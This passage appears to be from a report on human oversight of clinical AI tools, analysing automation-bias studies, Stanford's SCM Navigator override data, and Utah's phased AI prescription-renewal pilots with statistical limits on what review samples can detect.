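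Other results give little reason to expect that answering first protects reviewers strongly. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In the experiment where the AI's performance declined, participants who made their own assessment first were no better at noticing the decline.

Answering first also takes time. Everett's physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did. The difference was not statistically significant, but an extra 57 seconds on each of 120 proposals would add almost two hours to the nurse's day. The method is more practical for triage, where writing down a level takes only a few seconds. Its main benefit may be the record it leaves of changed ratings.

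### Showing how doubtful the advice is

Warning doctors about doubtful advice has better experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 physicians with AI training, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, yellow or green light. The rating averaged assessments by three LLMs from different model families.

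Doctors who saw both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the two together, the trial cannot show which one helped.

The traffic light may also work less well for errors an LLM makes by itself. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial, so other LLMs had a good chance of disagreeing with them. If several models miss the same fact, such as an operation recorded only in a scanned letter, they could all approve the wrong advice and the light would be green. The doctor might then check less carefully than with no light at all. Uncertainty displays can also be hard to read. The nurse managers, for example, misread the shaded bands in their staffing forecasts.

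### Hiding doubtful predictions

A stronger measure is to hide doubtful advice from the clinician. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated this with emergency department records from two medical centers. In their triage test, a first model predicted whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. A second model, the auditor, learned to identify when the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the system hid only those predictions.

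The researchers took the original urgency ratings from the records and used rules to simulate how clinicians would respond to the AI, so no clinicians took part. The simulated clinicians accepted every warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint, and 20% of warnings about other patients. When the first model was more accurate than the clinicians, the combination with an auditor outperformed the clinicians alone.

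One of the rules leaves out a dangerous kind of automation bias, in which a clinician drops a correct worry because the AI predicts a better outcome. This might happen if the software rated Joan's breathlessness as level 4. The simulated clinicians changed their rating only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had expected. The simulation also assumed that clinicians who saw no prediction would decide exactly as they had without AI.

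*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this second assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians treated simulated patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They treated the first three patients without AI. After that, an AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

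These are the results for the conditions where the system identified a potentially harmful prediction:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other causes.

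A real auditor would probably do worse, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. Familiarity with decision-support tools might help. Missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the others, but this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age and profession. In triage, a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary visit, so a clinic should be wary of hiding a prediction without telling the nurse to assess that risk separately.

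### Planting test errors

Airport security systems sometimes project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A clinic could plant errors among its AI proposals in the same way. If it planted one in every 100 proposals, a nurse who reviewed 600 a week would see six. If the nurse caught 40 of the 60 errors planted over ten weeks, the estimated catch rate would be 67%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

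So far, experiments such as Biro's have used planted errors to measure reviewers' performance rather than improve it. Frequent tests might keep a nurse alert, but the nurse might also learn to recognize the artificial errors and still miss the real ones. A nurse made too suspicious by planted errors might reject more good advice. The software would also have to block every planted error the nurse approved, since a test booking that reached Joan could do the same harm as a real mistake.

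### Losing skill through disuse

A reviewer needs enough skill to recognize a wrong answer, and relying on AI may erode that skill. The best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after.

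After an AI tool became available, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Sánchez (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Sánchez's review found no other direct evidence of such a decline. The doctors may have become used to waiting for a highlight on the screen. But the study was not randomized, and the mix of patients examined without AI may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

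The tools help while they are in use. In one randomized trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill therefore matters most when the tool is unavailable or wrong and patients depend on the reviewer.

Moving clinicians from in the loop to on the loop, as Rodman recommends, may not protect their skills, because a clinician who only watches the system gets even less practice. Sánchez suggests regularly auditing how well clinicians perform without AI, but nobody has yet established whether such audits make care safer. A hospital could combine an audit with the test of hiding the AI's triage rating at randomly chosen visits, and continue the test for several years to see whether its nurses' unaided ratings were getting worse.

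## Overrides: when clinicians reject the recommendation, and who turns out to be right

In most experiments on automation bias, the researchers knew which advice was wrong because they had planted the errors or had a confirmed diagnosis. When a doctor treating real patients overrides the software, meaning they act differently from its recommendation, the hospital can tell from the record that the two disagreed but not who was right.

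Stanford Health Care has published detailed figures on these disagreements for a tool called SCM Navigator. SCM stands for surgical co-management, in which a hospitalist (a doctor who specializes in treating inpatients) shares the care of a surgical patient who has other medical problems. For example, someone having a hip replaced may also have heart failure. Hospitalists traditionally find these patients by searching the list of upcoming operations.

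### How SCM Navigator works

Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*, describe the tool, which went live in September 2025 for neurosurgery, orthopedics, and ear, nose and throat surgery. It works through the next day's planned operations in four steps:

1. The software collects each patient's anesthesia assessment and medication list.
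2. An LLM compares them with written criteria, such as a past stroke, diabetes, heart failure or a serious heart rhythm problem. It answers "Affirmative" (a strong flag), "Maybe" (a weak flag) or "Negative", and quotes the passage that supports its answer.
3. Fixed rules assign "Negative" to patients who will go home the same day, have surgery at another site or belong to an outside group of doctors.
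4. The hospitalist sees the result in the patient's record, compares it with the chart, and clicks "Yes" (expects to co-manage the patient) or "No". A "No" opens an optional comment box.

The tool is A1 on the autonomy gradient because it arranges nothing by itself. By February 2026 it had triaged 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582 of them. Hospitalists recorded an answer for 1,077 cases, or 17% of those triaged.

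| | Hospitalist said yes | Hospitalist said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 272 | 163 | 435 |
| Weak flag | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| No flag | 19 | 571 | 590 |
| Total | 303 | 774 | 1,077 |

If the hospitalist's answer counts as correct, the tool's sensitivity is 284 of 303, or 94%, and its specificity is 571 of 774, or 74%. The paper reports 203 false positives in one place and 163 in another. The lower number leaves out the 40 rejected weak flags, which also explains the 78% specificity in the paper's discussion. Since the study counts both kinds of flag as positive, 203 is the right number.

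### Reading the charts again

Of the 203 rejections, 73 had little to do with medical judgment. Thirty patients needed a different level of care, often intensive care, where the co-management service does not work, and 22 were under a hospital service it does not cover. Another 11 were patients of the outside group of doctors, although the record did not show it, and ten operations had changed from inpatient to outpatient on the day of surgery. In all these cases the hospitalist had a good reason to reject the recommendation, and the tool either lacked the information or had no rule for using it.

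The largest group was 76 patients who met some of the criteria but whom the hospitalist did not consider complex enough. Wang and colleagues reviewed 30 of these patients' charts, 15 from patients the service later saw anyway and 15 from patients it never saw. They used only information from before the decision.

Of the 15 patients the service never saw, six met clear criteria for co-management. The other nine were borderline cases that one hospitalist might accept and another might leave to the surgeons. Of the 15 it saw later, six had a qualifying condition the hospitalist had overlooked, such as atrial fibrillation or diabetes requiring insulin.

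The rate was 6 of 15 (40%) in both groups, so hospitalists probably overlooked clear criteria in about 30 of the 76 cases. With only 30 charts reviewed, the true number could plausibly be from 19 to 44. The 40% rate should not be applied to all 203 rejections, because many of the others had sound practical reasons.

A later consultation does not prove that the hospitalist was wrong to say no. One older patient with high blood pressure and prediabetes met the criteria, but the hospitalist declined, and the surgeons asked for help when the patient later needed oxygen. The paper's main text attributes this kind of case to complexity that was not apparent at triage, while its supplementary table attributes it to the physician's practice style. Both explanations seem fair, because the hospitalist took a small risk that another doctor might not have taken.

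Wang and colleagues also reviewed all 19 cases in which the hospitalist said yes to a patient the tool had not flagged:

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The written criteria left out a relevant problem, such as active substance use | 7 |
| The anesthesia note was missing or incomplete | 2 |
| The LLM overlooked a qualifying condition in the note | 2 |
| A complication arose after triage | 2 |
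| The hospitalist apparently did not notice that the patient belonged to the outside group | 3 |
| The hospitalist apparently clicked "Yes" by mistake | 3 |

Only two of the 19 were LLM errors, so a better model following the same criteria could have prevented only those two, even though the tool runs on o3-mini, an OpenAI model far behind current ones. But a patient who goes without a hospitalist is affected the same way whether the model, the criteria or the note was at fault. The system as a whole missed 11 patients whom it could have caught with better criteria, notes or reading.

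### When the doctor's answer is the yardstick

The tool's 94% sensitivity means that it flagged 94% of the patients the hospitalists wanted to see. Treating this as the share it flagged of patients who needed co-management assumes that the hospitalists were always right, and Stanford's own data suggest that they were not.

Before launch, the team had tested the tool on 232 past operations against a stricter reference standard. Two attending physicians and a medical student reviewed each chart together and discussed it until they agreed. By this standard, hospitalists had found only 55% of eligible patients in their ordinary work, though they had never picked an ineligible one. The tool, using o3-mini, found 91%. After launch, hospitalists' everyday judgment became the reference standard.

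Suppose 100 patients are eligible and the hospitalists recognize 55 of them. A perfect tool would flag all 100, but 45 of its correct flags would count as false positives because the hospitalists missed those patients. Its positive predictive value would be 55%, close to the 58% that SCM Navigator achieved. A score like this could therefore come from an excellent tool whose users overlook many eligible patients, or from a tool that flags too many patients and users who correctly reject the extras. The chart reviews suggest that hospitalists overlooked some eligible patients and that the tool also flagged some ineligible ones.

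When hospitalists' judgments are the standard, their mistakes can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. If the tool and the hospitalist both miss a patient's heart failure, the case counts as a correct negative. A shared miss is more likely when the hospitalist sees the tool's answer first, as at Stanford. Hospitalists there agreed with 97% of the "Negative" results they responded to, but some may have done so without checking much further.

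One remedy is a silent trial, in which the software runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, with wide variation in how researchers described them and why they ran them. This keeps the tool from influencing the doctor's answer, but the doctor can still be wrong, so a hospital also needs a second opinion on a random sample of cases, including those where the doctor and the tool agreed.

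The 55% figure is also limited because the reviewers presumably applied much the same criteria as those in the LLM's instructions, and the team refined those instructions on the same 232 cases. The criteria are also broad. Diabetes alone is enough for a strong flag, so a hospitalist who leaves a fit patient with mild diabetes to the surgeons departs from the criteria but may do the patient no harm. To settle who was right, researchers would have to test whether such patients do better with a hospitalist. Wang and colleagues leave the tool's effect on patient outcomes to future research.

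### The 5,116 cases without an answer

Hospitalists answered for 30% of the strong flags but only 13% of the unflagged cases, so the 1,077 answers underrepresent the cases in which a patient could have been missed.

A rough correction for this is to assume that the unanswered cases in each category resembled the answered ones. The tool would then have correctly flagged about 929 patients and missed about 148, rather than the 19 on record. Its sensitivity would fall from 94% to 86%, and its specificity would rise from 74% to 87%.

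Even these figures may be wrong, because hospitalists chose which cases to answer. They may have clicked more often when they disagreed, or when the case was easy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiastic physicians may have given more than their share of the feedback. They also confirmed that many physicians who gave no feedback still used the tool as a first screen. If the tool wrongly returned "Negative" for one of their patients, it could be that nobody looked at that patient again.

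The paper reports no patient safety events in six months, but this is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. A surgical team that treats a patient's irregular heartbeat on day three may not realize that a hospitalist should have been involved from day one. Billing records could partly help, since they should show which of the 6,193 patients the service saw, but they would not show who needed to be seen.

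### What an override rate can and cannot tell

At Stanford, hospitalists rejected 42% of the flags they answered. This is lower than the rate for medication alerts, which warn doctors that a drug they are prescribing might interact with another or harm the patient. Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of these alerts, according to a systematic review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

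A high override rate alone cannot establish alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many unhelpful warnings that they stop reading them. People usually treat it as a sign of fatigue, and they may often be right. But if only one alert in ten matters, a doctor with perfect judgment will override 90% of them, and one who overrides only half is accepting a lot of bad advice.

When the doctor's answer is the reference standard, the override rate adds no information to the positive predictive value. SCM Navigator's flags have a positive predictive value of 58% because hospitalists accepted 58% of them and rejected 42%. Both figures come from the same clicks, so the 58% is not independent evidence of the software's accuracy. Averages can also hide large differences between users, as they did among the triage nurses, who varied in how often they agreed with TriageGO.

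Some published override rates do not measure clinicians' decisions. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting an override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. The researchers had an LLM diagnose 6,689 heart patients from old hospital records. A formula then scored each diagnosis on the LLM's stated confidence, its similarity to the diagnosis in the record, and the length of the text. A score below a cut-off counted as an override, although no doctor had accepted or rejected the diagnosis. The rate fell as the researchers adjusted the scoring and refined the model. The formula could not work in this form for a new patient, who has no final diagnosis for comparison.

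### Training the software on overrides

Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, argue that overrides are the most valuable data a clinical AI system produces. Developers already train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the model toward the preferred kind. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else makes a similar choice, but with expert knowledge and for a real patient. A doctor who modifies the recommendation provides even more information. If Dr. Brandt changes Joan Pruitt's return visit from four weeks to one, the software can learn that a visit was right but the interval was too long.

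They distinguish five kinds of override, because each calls for a different correction. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Joan tells Dr. Brandt that she has stopped taking her blood thinner, which is not in her record | The information the software receives |
| Judgment | Dr. Brandt has the same facts as the software but thinks four weeks is too long | The recommendation |
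| Workflow | Dr. Brandt agrees with a suggested blood test but has no time to arrange it today | Nothing in the model |
| Protocol | Clinic rules require a visit within two weeks for every patient with a clot | The rules the software knows |
| Capability | A new nurse practitioner has never managed a blood thinner and refers Joan to a specialist | The support the clinician gets |

Only the judgment override is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong. The software has to infer the kind of override from patterns, since clinicians rarely label their choices and are perhaps least likely to admit a lack of skill.

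The model at the center of the proposal estimates how likely a clinician is to prefer an alternative to the recommendation:

> P(clinician prefers the alternative) = σ(β × [R(alternative) − R(recommendation)])

R is the system's estimate of how good an action is for this patient in this organization. The function σ converts a number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. The weight β is larger for clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. If the alternative's R is one point higher, the predicted chance of choosing it is 88% for a clinician with a β of 2 and 62% for one with a β of 0.5. During training, the system adjusts R until the formula fits the choices clinicians made, and choices by skilled clinicians count for more.

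The weights are meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, the software correctly recommends that primary care clinicians start a certain heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 refer the patient to a cardiologist because they lack confidence with the drug. A system that counted every choice equally would learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug.

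Whether the weights solve this problem depends on their size. Each clinician's weight is β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is a skill score from 0 to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that a weighted vote decides the choice, and that the 35 have a κ of 0.2 and the other 15 a κ of 0.9. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the drug wins by 15 to 10.5. If β₀ is 0.5 instead, it loses by 21 to 24.5. Singh and colleagues describe their method as robust to suppression bias "by construction", which seems too strong because the result can depend on β₀, which somebody has to choose.

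The system bases a clinician's skill score partly on how well its own model predicts that clinician's choices, so a doctor who is right when the model is wrong may look unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patient outcomes. But doctors tend to refer sicker patients, who are also more likely to end up in the hospital, so a simple comparison could make a good referral look harmful. The researchers call for statistical methods that separate the effect of a decision from the patient's condition.

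Singh and colleagues also warn that the system could learn local habits. If a clinic's most experienced doctors all refer too few patients to cardiology, giving their choices extra weight will strengthen the habit. The system then recommends referral less often, so clinicians have fewer chances to correct it. Override rates fall and the system appears to work, while some patients who need a cardiologist never see one. If clinicians treat minority patients differently without a medical reason, the system could learn that too. The researchers suggest comparing the system's recommendations with guidelines and tracking those it has stopped making to detect such failures.

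A tool trained on Stanford's 203 rejections could correctly learn not to flag patients who are going to intensive care. It could also wrongly learn to stop flagging patients with atrial fibrillation, because some of the rejections came from hospitalists overlooking that condition. Hospitalists would then reject fewer flags even though the tool had become worse. Instead of training on overrides, the team could add the intensive care exclusion as a written rule that anyone can check.

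Singh and colleagues developed the proposal from work on a single platform and have not yet published tests of its predictions.

### What an override log should record

To learn from an override, someone has to be able to reconstruct it months later. If Dr. Brandt moves Joan's visit forward, a useful entry would include:

- the software's version, the information it used and what it recommended
- whether Dr. Brandt accepted, changed or rejected the recommendation, and what he did instead
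- his reason, chosen from a short menu
- what later happened to Joan, added when it is known

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a similar record for decisions in which the software's output materially affects care, but warns against indiscriminate paperwork meant only to protect the clinician. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of the deployed version, even if the vendor supplies the updates. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a rise in overrides came from a change in the doctors' behavior or from a new version of the model.

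The log should include acceptances and cases without a response, since Stanford's largest gap is there. But each entry has to be quick, because ten extra seconds on each of 120 proposals would take 20 minutes of a nurse's day. Singh and colleagues consider even ten seconds too long for a busy system and recommend one or two clicks. Quick clicks also produce mistakes, such as the three apparent misclicks among the 19 patients SCM Navigator seemed to have missed.

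*Validation is not enough* notes that a hospital may need days or weeks to establish which patients had sepsis. In the meantime, it can monitor how often alerts appear, whether clinicians acknowledge them, how soon they act, and whether data are missing. These measures can show that something has changed, but not whether the decisions were right.

Singh and colleagues would also give supervisors a dashboard of each clinician's apparent skill gaps. Supervisors could use it to target training. But clinicians who know that overrides count against them may accept more recommendations, which would make the data less reliable and encourage automation bias. A clinic could reduce this risk by keeping the log separate from performance reviews, though the log might still be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

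### Who keeps watch after launch

A log is of little use if nobody reads it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies found none with a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Yesil does not name the review's authors or journal, and searches have not found the review. This makes the finding hard to rely on, especially as support for the article's broader claim that oversight "vanishes" once software goes live.

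Evans (2026) reviewed 32 guidance frameworks for developing and evaluating clinical decision support that learns from data. None suggested involving health professionals in monitoring after launch, and nine made no recommendations about involving them at any stage. Hospitals may do more than the frameworks recommend. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that studies report the involvement of clinical staff inconsistently and selectively, so a paper that doesn't mention oversight may still describe a system that has it.

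Oversight can also lapse because nobody is sure whose job it is. According to *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026), organizations do not always make clear who must monitor a clinical AI system and correct it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track the software's stability and changes in its performance, while hospitals check that it is safe in their own workflow. It also describes user complaints alone as an inadequate warning system. A patient the software should have flagged but didn't is unlikely to complain.

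Continuous oversight is feasible. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent in clinical use whose operators combine live clinician feedback with technical monitoring, controlled experiments and cost tracking. Stanford's feedback form is another working example, despite its low response rate.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) suggests checking whether clinicians' reviews led to changes, and calls oversight without such changes "monitoring without learning". Stanford's reviews identified specific repairs, such as adding substance use to the criteria and excluding patients bound for intensive care. The team kept the LLM's instructions fixed throughout the study, so it has yet to show that these repairs reduce the number of missed patients.

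## When the system acts without approval of each case

Stanford's hospitalists can reject a flag before anyone acts on it. At level A3 of the autonomy gradient and above, clinicians can only set limits beforehand or check afterwards. Utah has a written plan for moving to this kind of oversight in stages. In its pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions, doctors start by approving every renewal and, if the earlier stages go well, end by checking a small sample.

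The prescription pilot is also relevant to scheduling. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a visit, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). If software renews Joan Pruitt's blood thinner for 90 days without a visit, it may also postpone her next appointment.

### What Utah waived

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its contract with Doctronic is final, although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The program went live that December (Deseret News, 2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026.

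Normally, only licensed professionals can authorize a prescription renewal. For the pilot, Utah's licensing division agreed not to take action against the software's renewals as unlawful practice, and it relaxed some telehealth rules. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

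If Joan lived in Utah and took apixaban, a common blood thinner, she would verify her identity online and photograph the bottle. The software would check a national record of dispensed prescriptions and ask about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It could then renew her prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but could not change the dose or start a new drug. It would have to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and Joan or her pharmacist could also ask for a doctor.

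The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) later proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the state's medical licensing board, records the removal of one drug. This is consistent with the figure of 191 in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

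### How review is supposed to shrink

| | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| Phase One | first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Phase Two | next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| Phase Three | everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Published accounts of this plan differ. Fierce Healthcare describes review of a 10% sample in Phase Two and random sampling in Phase Three, but the agreement requires doctors to review every Phase Two renewal. The office can amend the plan in writing, but in April 2026 it still described Phase Two as having a clinician review prescriptions soon after they were issued.

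JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* puts the threshold for Phase One at 250 renewals "for a given drug class". The agreement sets the threshold at the first 250 patients across all drugs, and Healthesystems interprets it the same way.

A separate count for each of the nine drug classes would require 2,250 reviews before the software could act alone, nine times as many as a single count. With a single count, some classes get very little scrutiny. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If each patient renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would see six or seven renewals from that class in all of Phase One.

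The pilot would move from A2 to A3 between Phase One and Phase Two. This is the most important change, even though doctors review 100% of renewals in both phases. In Phase One, a doctor who spots a mistake can stop the prescription. In Phase Two, the patient may already have taken the first tablets, and the doctor can then only limit the harm.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

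These are the percentages applied to 1,000 requests:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed | 655 |
| – only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| – neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| – doctor considered this overly cautious | 87 |

Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves can only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor can reverse a "no" from the first, but nobody rechecks the first doctor's 655 approvals. Even if the second doctor had decided by coin toss, the rate would have risen from 91% to 95.5%. If the pilot had instead required both doctors to approve, and the second had independently questioned 9% of the first doctor's approvals, the rate would have been about 83%.

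The first and second doctors questioned the same renewal 3% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each had questioned 9% of renewals at random. This suggests that some of the disputed renewals were doubtful and not just questioned by an overly strict reviewer. But a request for more information doesn't prove that the renewal would have harmed anyone.

All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook the same problems. The AI office acknowledges in its memorandum that a pharmacy record may lack recent laboratory values and hospital discharge summaries. Suppose a hospital stopped Joan's apixaban last week after a bleed, but the prescription still looks active and she doesn't mention the change. The AI would recommend renewal, the doctor would agree, and their shared error would raise the agreement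 rate.

According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable benchmark, but it measures only consistency. Two doctors working from the same incomplete record can agree and both be wrong. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which was not part of the pilot's original plan.

Doctors judged 31% of the AI's escalations too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would save patients and doctors time, but the added approvals would be in cases the software had previously flagged as doubtful. The 91% figure does not cover those cases. The state ought to require a new period of full review after such a change, at least for the newly approved kinds of case. Its AI office has said that it welcomes overcaution in a new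 system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

### The licensing board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the program only after it had gone live. In a letter of April 20, 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the program's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signatories argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May.

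The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. Officials promised not to begin Phase Two until Phase One had demonstrated consistent safety. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

This reply is a reasonable defense of Phase One, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which was to renewals without a doctor's reassessment. The later phases are meant to allow those renewals. The safeguard in Phase One is not evidence that they will be safe, because the state plans to remove it.

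The AI office's memorandum, published two weeks later, makes a better argument for the later phases. Ordinary renewals often get little individual attention, because a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a full medical record could exclude many of the people the program is supposed to help.

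The office concedes, however, that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, without making either compulsory. For apixaban, it proposed questions about bleeding and recent procedures, an initial 30-day supply, a doctor's visit at about day 90, and current laboratory results on file. The last proposal seems inconsistent with the office's statement that the list already excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

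Relations seem to have improved since then. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that on May 21 the board ratified its letter unanimously and voted to meet with the AI office about regulating the pilots. The office has set up a working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### More companies, and the phase Utah has reached

In October 2026 Utah approved AI pilots from three more companies. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's by letting an AI issue first prescriptions. It covers skin treatments for adults with non-severe acne, and the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

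A physician approves the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before they are issued, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the next 500 patients, a physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week. August AI plans to authorize routine refills, and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercise programs. Neither had begun by October 8.

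Utah also signed contracts with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report back (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The October announcement included outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

Doctronic's pilot was still in Phase One in November 2026, since Tanner reported then that a licensed practitioner was authorizing every request. The pilot therefore has no results yet from renewals that the AI issued without a doctor's approval. In July the company had expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's original 12 months ended in late October, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

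### What 250 cases without a serious error would prove

About three months after launch, the AI office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had used a previously published risk scale to rate the cases in which doctors disagreed with its AI, and the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. If Phase One ends after 250 cases with no serious error, is the software safe enough to act alone?

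If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.2%. Even if Phase One had no serious errors, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 12 per 1,000 renewals, at the usual 95% confidence level. It could also be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the number of cases:

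| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's Phase One) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's Phases One and Two) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These bounds assume that the reviewer recognizes every serious error. The doctors in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the errors in their drafts. If Utah's reviewers also caught only one in three, finding no serious errors in 250 cases would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about 3.6%.

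The bounds also depend on later patients resembling the earlier ones. The first people to sign up for an AI refill may be younger or healthier than those who follow, and the AI office mentions self-selection as an unknown. A change to the software or the drug list weakens the evidence further. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product without the scrutiny the product received at the start.

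### What a 10% sample can catch

In Phase Three, a doctor who checks a random 10% of renewals has a 10% chance of examining any particular error. The chance of examining at least one of n errors is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It takes 22 errors for this chance to reach 90%. The agreement also allows a 5% sample, which takes 45 errors to reach the same chance.

If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, 22 errors would occur in about 22,000 renewals. If the reviewer recognized only a third of the errors in the sample, 68 errors would have to occur for a 90% chance of catching one. With monthly review, a patient with a 30-day renewal may finish the tablets before a doctor looks at the case.

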